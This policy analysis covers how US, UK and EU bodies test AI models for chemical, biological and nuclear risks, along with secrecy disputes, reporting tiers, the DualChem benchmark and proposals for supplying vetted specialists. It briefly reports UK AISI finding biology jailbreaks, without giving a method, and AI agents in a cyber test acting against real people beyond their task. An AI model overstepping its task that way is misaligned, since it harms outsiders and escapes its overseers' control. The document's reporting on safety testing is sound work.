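CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that several AI companies agreed, under a separate White House accord, to hire an external auditor for model safety by 31 December. The White House gave the most detail about controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. An auditor could also look at weapons tests, but the published commitments don't require that.

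### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the beginning of August. By 10 September they had not published it, and CBS News found no sign of when they might. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper, who works at the center, said the public had a right to know how the government was interpreting the law.

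Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and he called the process "productive". The public does not know what the review covered.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the rules by early September, while most open-source developers had not. A coalition from the left and right wanted the government to publish the rules.

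Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued for it on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues on the group's behalf that the executive branch is choosing, without any oversight, which companies can release products and who can use them. That claim goes further than the order's text, which forbids compulsory licensing, but outsiders cannot check how the framework works in practice.

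The first response was 132 pages from the White House science office. Screenshots in Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, show that almost everything of substance was blank. On 30 October, the government refused to release any of another 30 records, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

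The refusal came with an index that describes each record without revealing its contents. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The last is a draft executive order from May that discusses legal authority.

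The government relied on four exemptions in the Act:

- Exemption 1 covers classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects. Here the government cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information.
- Exemption 4 covers confidential business information.
- Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications.

It withheld the framework under all of these except Exemption 4. The claim that the framework is classified is a little surprising, because the order calls the benchmarks classified but not the framework. In September, a White House spokesperson had also defended keeping some unclassified material private, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Classification may still be justified if the framework reveals part of the benchmarks. No court appears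 to have ruled on this.

If someone requested the results of a government biology test, the agency would probably cite some of the same exemptions. It could argue that the developer supplied the model and its documents in confidence, but the cybersecurity law would be a poor fit. For nuclear results, the agency could cite the Atomic Energy Act under Exemption 3.

The government has also restricted what its testers publish on their own initiative. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told the centre in June to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who wanted the reports to resume, asked the White House about the pause in a letter published on 30 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

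The pause was either temporary or incomplete, because NIST's website now lists the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-June. The centre may still not be free to publish findings about American models, which are more awkward for the government and come with confidentiality agreements.

More information may emerge next year. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to question CAISSI's changed mission, its evaluations and its independence. Members can hold closed hearings on classified results, so Congress could check the testers' work even if the public never sees the results.

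### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in early 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like its US counterpart, CAISI, it tests models by agreement with developers and cannot block a release. The publication Transformer estimates that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

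Chemical and biological misuse has been one of UK AISI's main subjects from the start. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said models had overtaken people with doctorates on its open-ended questions in those fields. AISI's testers also looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. They needed about ten minutes to find one in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. Publishing those times shows outsiders that safeguards can improve quickly, while giving attackers almost no useful information.

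When the government renamed UK AISI, it said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which runs the chemical and biological research site at Porton Down. That gives the institute a way to consult specialists whom a private company might find hard to reach. The institute's own staff go through security checks, and some posts require higher clearance. There is no public information on how often laboratory scientists grade a model's answers.

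UK AISI's work is more visible to the public than that of its American counterpart, CAISI. Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI's testing may be better, but CAISI may also have shared its findings privately or asked the companies not to mention them.

Government testers can have security problems too. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It resumed most testing around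 the start of October. The incident did not involve weapons knowledge, but an institute that holds models with reduced safeguards has to keep both the models and their answers under control.

American policy could also limit what UK AISI can test. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it is not known whether the unpublished American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to the most capable models. This would affect chemical and biological testing more than the order's focus on cyber suggests, because testers use the same copy of a model for every subject.

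### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the largest general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The duties for these models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, and it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

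The EU's 2025 code of practice singles out four "systemic risks": CBRN, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs agrees to assess all four for its most capable models and send the AI Office a report before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

The code also expects developers to use qualified independent evaluators. One of the exceptions applies if a company searches early and still can't find anyone suitable. This could excuse a lot of missing tests for nuclear and chemical weapons risks, where few people are suitable and many of them can't speak freely. The AI Office will have to decide whether a company has searched hard enough.

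The office buys much of its expertise. In 2025, it invited bids for technical assistance worth about €9 million in total, with a separate contract for CBRN risks. Contractors can build tests without the Commission having to recruit its own weapons specialists. But national security remains the responsibility of member states, so the office can't order French weapons designers to grade a model's answers to nuclear questions.

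| | Weapons risks covered | Access to models | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISSI | Biological and chemical; other agencies cover nuclear | Voluntary agreements | Some reports, with a pause from June 2026 |
| NSA, under the June order | None named | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Neither the framework nor results |
| UK AISI | Mainly chemical and biological | Voluntary agreements | Research reports and findings in system cards |
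| EU AI Office | CBRN | Legal power to demand access | Mostly summaries by the companies |

The AI Office has the strongest powers and the least access to military secrets. It has had enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them. UK AISI depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily but can draw on defence scientists in its own government.

### Who may see which part of a test

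The developers have their own scheme for deciding who sees results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts biological test material into three tiers.

| Tier | Audience | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Everyone | Research question, general methods, participants' experience, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results |
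| 3 | Those responsible for dealing with the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private question sets |

Material can move from one tier to another depending on the results. For example, a report should normally name the models it covers, but not if this would direct attackers to a model with an unfixed weakness. The Forum suggests that testers could share a weakness more widely after the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

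Its paper also records an argument that developers should be more open when they say a model can't do something dangerous. If the developer is right, an attacker has less to learn, and the public has more need to check the claim. The argument is good, but it depends on the developer being right, because detailed evidence for a mistaken claim could show an attacker how close the model came to doing the dangerous thing.

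The tiers cover only biology. The Forum's members are AI companies, which have an interest in what their critics can see. Because "trusted" is vague, a developer can also favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. The scheme would be more convincing if someone other than the developer decided who qualified.

Non-disclosure agreements may prevent testers from revealing the prompts, the answers, their own opinions and even the developer's name, which is why David Relman could describe an alarming conversation but not identify the company. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a tester who could publish freely might reveal an unreleased product or a working plan for an attack.

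A confidentiality agreement can prevent testers from revealing that they disagree with the developer about whether a model is safe. Federal trade secrets law protects people who report suspected crimes to officials in confidence, but it may not help a virologist who thinks a release is legal and reckless. A better contract would keep dangerous details secret while letting testers say whether they agreed with the developer's conclusion.

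STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, concerns what goes into the public report. It asks developers to explain:

- why a test is relevant to a real threat;
- how they built and graded it;
- which version of the model they used, and how hard they tried to get its best performance;
- how the model scored;
- how people did on the same test;
- what the results meant for the developer's decision.

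A developer can answer most of these questions without publishing anything dangerous. STREAM covers question sets but not expert red-teaming, which provides much of the evidence on the most serious threats. A report could therefore follow the standard closely and still include little about the exercise that determined its conclusion.

Developers usually keep sensitive material out of system cards in one of two ways. They may describe it in general terms, as when OpenAI says that a task involves evading screening but doesn't give the method. Or they may omit the results, as Anthropic openly did with the NNSA's nuclear tests. Readers can take an omission into account if the developer discloses it, but if the card doesn't mention a test at all, they can't tell whether it went badly or nobody ran it.

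### What outsiders can check in a biological result

Readers can learn a lot from a few harmless numbers. For example, OpenAI published the scores and the number of refusals from GPT-6 Astra's test on tacit laboratory knowledge, but not the questions.

Astra correctly answered 38 of the 44 questions it didn't refuse, or 86%, compared with the experts' 80%. But with so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 94%, so its true score on such questions could be below the experts'. The refused questions may also have been harder or easier than the rest. Astra appears close to expert level on this test, but not clearly better.

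Nobody outside OpenAI could have worked this out without the number of refusals, and it's hard to see how publishing that number could help anyone make a weapon.

The figures can't show whether the questions were any good. Some reference answers might be wrong, or the test might reward textbook knowledge instead of practical experience. To find out, someone has to read the questions, which OpenAI has good reason to keep private. Publishing them could reveal useful laboratory advice, and future models might learn the answers during training.

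A second group of specialists could read a random sample of the questions under a confidentiality agreement, then publish how many answers they disputed. UK AISI or CAISI could organise this for several developers at once. It would take a few days of expert time, and the public would learn more from it than from a statement that the government had reviewed the model.

The same approach would partly work for nuclear tests. The NNSA could publish the number of questions and whether a second specialist had checked the grading, even if it had to keep the score secret. There is a weaker case for keeping a testing programme's rules secret than its questions and answers, as long as officials remove anything that reveals the secret benchmarks.

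Publishing scores can be risky when anyone can download the models, because an attacker could use a high score on a virology test to choose which one to get. A government tester that found such a score would have good reason to show it to other agencies and DNA suppliers before publishing it, so that they could improve their defences.

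## Proposals to connect company and government specialists

An expert pipeline is a standing arrangement that supplies vetted specialists to the people who test AI models. Without one, each developer has to find its own specialists whenever it has a model to test. Since 2024, several organisations have proposed more permanent arrangements. Some want to give company employees access to secrets, others want government laboratories to do the testing, and others want to collect specialists' knowledge in a form that software can reuse.

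Nobody has built a complete pipeline between company and government specialists. The government has produced a few parts of one, and it closed the office that made the earliest detailed recommendations.

### Homeland Security's report of 2024

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required a report on how AI might contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), wrote it. According to MeriTalk, the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, academics and outside evaluators contributed. The office finished the 24-page report in April 2024, and DHS released it on 21 June.

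One passage, quoted in Axios' *DHS* (2024), attributes part of the risk to "inconsistent access to relevant CBRN expertise" and calls for industry, government and academia to keep talking. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told FedScoop in *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* that the big developers all wanted to do a good job, but "they're not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

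Two of the recommendations would have helped connect company and government specialists. Under the first, evaluators and red-teamers who passed a background check or obtained a security clearance would receive government training in recognising CBRN threats, including specific high-risk materials and ways of spreading them. Under the second, federal agencies would agree on common guidance about what to classify where AI and CBRN weapons overlap. Without such guidance, one agency could allow a company to discuss a result while another forbade it.

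The report also called for a standard framework for outside testing before a model's release, and for questions with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop found it unclear what these questions and thresholds would involve.

The recommendations were not binding. A DHS spokesperson told Defense One (*DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats*) that the office would "explore how to operationalize" them through existing coordination groups. Seven months after the report's release, President Trump revoked the order that had required it.

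The office, which had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*, has since closed. Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026) reports that Congress dissolved it in the department's 2026 spending bill and dispersed its work, money and staff within DHS. The office's training manager wrote that her group had moved to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. That account comes from a specialist blog, but it fits the administration's 2026 budget request, which proposed the same thing. A later budget proposed a separate weapons office inside the department's cybersecurity agency, according to AFCEA, a defence communications association, so the arrangement may change again.

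There is no public evidence that the government offered the training or issued the common guidance on classification, although it could have issued the guidance in secret. Outside testing before release has made more progress, through CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers. Those agreements came from the Commerce Department, and it is unclear whether the DHS report influenced them.

### Five designs for a pipeline

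| Design | How it would run | Constraint it removes | Constraint it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearing company staff | The government clears a few named employees and briefs them in secure rooms | The company can learn which threats worry officials | Those employees can't repeat what they learn to uncleared colleagues |
| Lending government specialists | An agency sends a specialist to work at a developer for some months | The company gets scarce expertise without hiring it away | The specialist still owes the government secrecy |
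| Testing by national laboratories | Any developer can send in a model, and laboratory staff test it on a secure system | Graders can compare answers with secret information | The company gets only what the laboratory may release |
| A cleared independent body | An organisation with secure rooms and cleared staff tests models for both sides | Neither the developer nor an agency with its own interests does the grading | It still needs a government sponsor and can't publish secrets |
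| A shared roster | Vetted specialists take a common course and then work for any approved tester | Finding and vetting people happens once, not before every test | A place on the roster gives nobody access to secrets or an export licence |

Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero (2024) make the clearest proposal for giving company staff security clearances. Their *Response to DOE RFI*, which sets out the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's advice to the Energy Department, proposes regular discussions between government and industry in which designated company employees would seek clearances. Biosecurity experts from universities, non-profits and industry would teach both sides. The government could copy the way its cybersecurity agency shares threat information, some of it classified, with private companies.

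The reasoning is that developers understand their models best, while people in government and the life sciences understand the threats. In November 2023 the center had brought together 51 people from industry, government, universities and think tanks. The industry participants said they were ready to work with the government but wanted to know which risks mattered most and how to measure whether their models posed them.

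Clearances would help with the first of those requests. The usual difficulty of finding a sponsor may be avoidable, because DHS has for years sponsored clearances for some employees of companies that run critical infrastructure, even without a classified contract. But a cleared employee who learns that officials worry about a particular production method can't tell the uncleared engineer who writes the filter. The agency would also have to prepare a version the engineer may read, as the NNSA did with its list of nuclear indicators.

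Lending specialists has had fewer advocates, and no prominent proposal appears to apply it to weapons tests of AI models. The law complicates such loans. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, federal agencies can lend staff to universities and some non-profits, but not to ordinary companies. The Defense Department runs a separate exchange programme that includes companies, but employees who take part must afterwards serve the government for twice as long as they were away.

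Lending a government specialist to a company could work well in chemistry and biology, where much of what the specialist knows is unclassified. A weapons designer on loan would be much less useful, because the "no comment" rule would still apply at the company's office.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies recruit leading AI researchers, so that the government could keep evaluating new models. This recruitment would give government weapons experts leading AI specialists to work with, but it would not bring weapons expertise into companies.

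The most ambitious proposal for testing by national laboratories is a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department run a testing programme, including classified tests, and require developers of the largest models to take part before deployment. The bill doesn't appear to have become law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) is milder, suggesting new ways for developers, evaluators, military operators and national laboratories to collaborate securely, along with joint red-teaming, technical briefings and regular dialogues.

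Those suggestions followed a meeting of more than 60 people in February 2026. They need some caution because the meeting mostly concerned the use of AI inside nuclear forces, such as in early warning or maintenance, and not whether a chatbot could help someone build a bomb. The federation also presented them as options for discussion and didn't claim that the participants endorsed them. Still, it identified a problem that applies to both subjects. Policymakers often know too little about current models to write precise rules, and developers know too little about nuclear operations to anticipate how their systems would behave there.

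Anthropic's partnership with the NNSA already works like laboratory testing for one developer. If it were open to every developer, the laboratories could put the same secret questions to every model and compare the results, which no company can do. But the laboratories need the people who can grade the answers, their weapons designers, for work on American nuclear forces. The federation cites a Congressional Budget Office projection that operating, maintaining and modernising those forces will cost nearly $1 trillion over a decade.

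The idea of a cleared independent body is closest to Mingyan Liu's suggestion that federally funded research centres, which are outside the government agencies, assess models. An older precedent is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, many with clearances, who have advised the US government on defence since 1960. Its members keep their university jobs, so they depend less on pleasing the government than government employees do. But the group still depends on government funding. In 2019 the Pentagon ended JASON's main contract, and the group survived because the NNSA agreed to fund it instead.

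Part of that role already exists for unclassified work. Scale AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI models, became the first independent evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor.

The DHS training proposal might have grown into a shared roster of specialists. Member states nominate experts to a similar United Nations roster, which the Secretary-General can draw on to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack, and several governments train them. A roster for AI testing would record each specialist's field, nationality and clearance, and use one confidentiality agreement for all developers. A common course could also get graders to assume the same kind of attacker and the same alternative sources of information when they judge answers. For foreign specialists, a fixed list of names would suit the multi-year export authorisations that companies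 can already request.

The right design depends on the type of weapon. For biology, chemistry and explosives, a roster would be cheaper and faster than clearing people, and most of the work wouldn't need secret information. For nuclear weapons, there is little choice but to use the laboratories or a body with equivalent access. Clearing company staff makes most sense as an addition to either approach, so that they can tell a developer what to worry about.

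### OpenAI's single front door

A company that wants government help may have to approach several agencies. In his October 2025 letter to the White House, Lehane proposed that CAISI become the "front door" to the federal government. CAISI would be the central body for evaluation, red-teaming and coordination between agencies, and would combine its results with intelligence. It would also work with the Frontier Model Forum on technical information and best practices.

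This proposal alone wouldn't connect companies with government specialists, because the centre would still need access to those specialists. Lehane asked the government to give it enough staff, "including experts on frontier AI models", but didn't mention weapons experts in that request. Presumably weapons experts would come from other agencies, as in the TRAINS taskforce.

In the letter, Lehane also asked for liability protections for companies that worked with the centre, such as exemption from state laws on the safety of frontier models. Sensitive technical data that they shared voluntarily would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The second request has a reasonable basis, since a developer will be reluctant to hand over a list of its model's weaknesses if a competitor could request it. But the government has already withheld its testing framework under the existing exemptions,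 and a new one would make it even harder for outsiders to judge the tests. Lehane also proposed, however, that the centre publish an annual report on its evaluations and red-teaming, which would give the public more information than it gets now.

In the letter, OpenAI also said the government was short of AI chips in its classified cloud systems, and suggested that private investors help pay for classified data centres, a plan it called "Classified Stargate". More of this computing capacity could shorten the wait for a secret test. OpenAI would be an obvious candidate to run its models there, so the proposal serves its business too.

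A single point of contact in government would save companies time, especially small ones that don't know whom to call, but one decision could shut it down. When officials reportedly told the centre in June 2026 to pause its public reports, companies could still talk to the Energy Department separately. The centre would also struggle to handle the whole government's dealings with AI developers on its small budget.

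### A task group and a request for information

In May 2026, NIST revived a consortium it had set up two years earlier to get advice on AI measurement. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the renamed NIST AI Consortium has six task groups, one on chemical and biological security. Membership had grown from about 200 organisations at the start to about 280. The AI Action Plan had recommended that the consortium work with industry on the science of measuring AI.

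The task group could become a place where company and university specialists agree on methods, but it is an odd basis for a pipeline. Its members are organisations, so membership doesn't show that any particular virologist is available or suitable. NIST said it would choose applicants with relevant technical capabilities on a "first-come, first-served basis", which favours organisations that apply quickly. There is also little record to judge the group by, because NIST had not published the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements.

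On 1 December 2025 the NNSA also asked AI developers, cloud companies, universities and think tanks for information on "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security", with replies due by 23 January 2026. According to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA requests info on AI capabilities in national security* (2025), the topics included classified environments for developing and running AI, data for training it, and forms of partnership.

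The agency made the request a week after Trump launched the Genesis Mission. It wanted AI for its own work and was not offering to test developers' models, but the same infrastructure would serve both purposes. If a developer's model already runs on a classified NNSA system for scientists to use, a weapons designer could test it there without a new installation. The developer and the agency would still have to agree to the testing and decide what the developer may be told.

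### DualChem and what a question set can store

The most concrete recent product of cooperation between a company and the government is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. Scale AI and CAISSI released it in late October 2026, about 20 months after they signed a research agreement in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose chemistry when Scale asked where to begin.

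DualChem uses ambiguous questions that either a chemist with a good reason or someone with bad intentions could ask, whereas earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests. The questions cover areas such as molecular design, synthesis procedures and the handling of information. Experts selected them, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them.

Scale ran about 30 models on the set. A typical model answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. With 600 questions, sampling error alone gives each score a margin of roughly four points either way, so chance could explain a gap of two or three points between models, but not the gap between the typical and best scores.

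The models' ratings of how serious a question was differed significantly from the experts'. Even when a model identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. Scale's researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

These are Scale's own figures. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, said the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model, but accuracy alone doesn't measure that gain. Human chemists' scores on the same questions would help show whether 67% is impressive.

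DualChem can still save a great deal of expert time. Once a specialist has written a question, settled on the answer and rated the danger, a computer can apply those judgements to every later model. Suppose each question took four hours of expert work to write and review, or 2,400 hours for the whole set. Suppose an expert would need ten minutes to judge one model's answer to one question by hand, or 100 hours per model. These figures are invented but plausible, and they imply that creating the set took as much expert time as judging 24 models by hand. Scale has already tested about 30.

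Developers without their own specialists can also benefit if the questions are public. WMDP, a 2024 question set that Scale helped to create, includes 408 multiple-choice questions on chemistry. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used them to compare a Meta coding model with three others, without needing new chemists. The scores ranged from 64.6% to 76.5%. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the same questions to test another model and its rivals, and reported scores from 58.6% to 78.2%.

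The simplest of several ways that specialists' judgement, once stored in test questions, goes out of date is that models improve until the questions no longer distinguish between them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), examined this problem in biology using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Many tasks no longer provided useful information, but a harder group still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real attacks. Specialists could therefore replace the easy questions and keep the rest.

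Scale has kept DualChem's questions private so that models can't learn the answers in training. As a result, small developers can't run the test on their own, and outside chemists can't check the answers for mistakes.

A change in the threat is harder to notice, because DualChem would keep producing precise scores on the wrong subject if attackers turned to a method that nobody had considered in 2026. Fixed questions also can't replace live red-teaming. The Beam report acknowledges that WMDP's chemistry questions don't show whether a model would give hazardous help in an interactive setting.

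### How many specialists would a pipeline need?

A rough estimate needs only three numbers:

specialists needed = models per year × specialist hours per model ÷ hours each specialist can give per year

Suppose six large developers each release four models a year that need a full assessment, or 24 in total. (Anthropic alone had at least five in 2026.) Assume each model takes 600 hours of work on biological risks, 200 on chemical risks and 200 on nuclear and radiological risks. The biology figure allows for something like Anthropic's two Mythos 5.2 scenarios, which could have taken up to 512 hours, plus grading. This estimate excludes explosives because specialists in that field are easier to find.

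The total is 24,000 hours a year. A full-time specialist might have 1,600 hours for testing, while a professor who helps out for two weeks a year has 80.

| Case | Models per year | Hours per model | Total hours | Full-time specialists | Specialists giving two weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 12 | 500 | 6,000 | 4 | 75 |
| Middle | 24 | 1,000 | 24,000 | 15 | 300 |
| High | 40 | 3,000 | 120,000 | 75 | 1,500 |

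Fifteen full-time specialists would equal about 6% of the federal staff that the DHS weapons office had before it closed. Nuclear and radiological testing would take three of them in the middle case. Borrowing specialists for two weeks at a time takes 20 times as many people, which partly explains why specialists seem so scarce to developers.

An annual average understates how many specialists are needed in the rush before a release. If a developer has three weeks for testing, a specialist who works 40 hours a week can contribute 120 hours, so a 1,000-hour assessment needs nine people at once. Three such assessments in the same three weeks would need 25. The specialists would also need the right expertise, since an available chemist can't fill in for a virologist.

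The number of hours per model is the weakest assumption. It could be lower, because not every participant in an exercise has to be a specialist, or much higher if a new kind of threat appears. The estimate also leaves out laboratory trials, where novices do most of the work. Even so, the middle case suggests that a few dozen people in permanent jobs could do the work of several hundred occasional helpers, if somebody employs them and developers are willing to share them.

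### Objections

The most common worry is that AI companies will outbid the government for the specialists it needs. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, less than half of what OpenAI has offered a weapons-risk researcher. A lending programme with a duty to return, or a roster that lets people keep their jobs, would limit the damage. Few people are involved in biology and chemistry, but in nuclear weapons design even three departures could hurt, which is another argument for bringing the models to the laboratories. Pay isn't the only reason people leave, though, and after biosecurity specialists left the government in 2025, companies may for now be employing people the government would not have kept.

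Specialists who depend on developers for their income may also become reluctant to criticise them. One remedy is for developers to pay a fee for each model into a common fund, and for whoever runs the roster, rather than the developers, to assign the graders.

DualChem shows that government involvement doesn't guarantee that a test is independent of AI developers. In June 2025, four months after Scale signed its agreement with the government, Meta bought 49% of Scale. A company that Meta nearly half owns therefore helped to write a government test for Meta's competitors. There is no evidence that Meta's stake influenced the questions, but this would be easier to rule out if chemists with no connection to either company checked a sample of the questions.

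Most foreign nationals cannot get security clearances, and people who do get them are restricted in what they can say afterwards. A confidentiality agreement with a company can have an end date, but the duty to protect classified information lasts for life, and people who hold clearances often have to submit their writing for government review. If the best-known independent biologists all obtained clearances, the public debate would lose some of its most useful critics. It is therefore sensible to clear few people, and only for work that needs it. The proposal by Hanke and colleagues allows for this, because the outside experts in their forum would teach both sides and only designated company staff would seek clearances.

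Any of these designs could end up serving only the largest companies, which can afford lawyers, secure rooms and staff for meetings in Washington. Lehane's letter proposes that the centre develop a strategy for working with start-ups, but gives no details. Small developers matter because many release downloadable models. A national laboratory could reserve part of its time for these developers, or CAISSI could run DualChem on any model for free. Either would cost much less than a full red-teaming exercise, and a low DualChem score might be enough to show that a small model doesn't need the full exercise.

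The last objection is that a pipeline would teach more people about weapons. DHS wanted to train evaluators in specific materials and ways of spreading them, knowledge an attacker would also want. Vetting doesn't remove the danger. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence scientist with a security clearance, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it.

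The danger depends on who takes the course. Teaching weapons subjects to hundreds of software testers would create a new risk for a modest benefit. A program for a few dozen people could instead recruit specialists who already have the knowledge and limit each of them to their own field. A virologist or a retired bomb technician usually lacks experience with AI models. A course could teach them to question a model persistently, distinguish a refusal from a lack of knowledge, and grade an answer so that a colleague would give it the same mark. That training would contain very little that an attacker could use.
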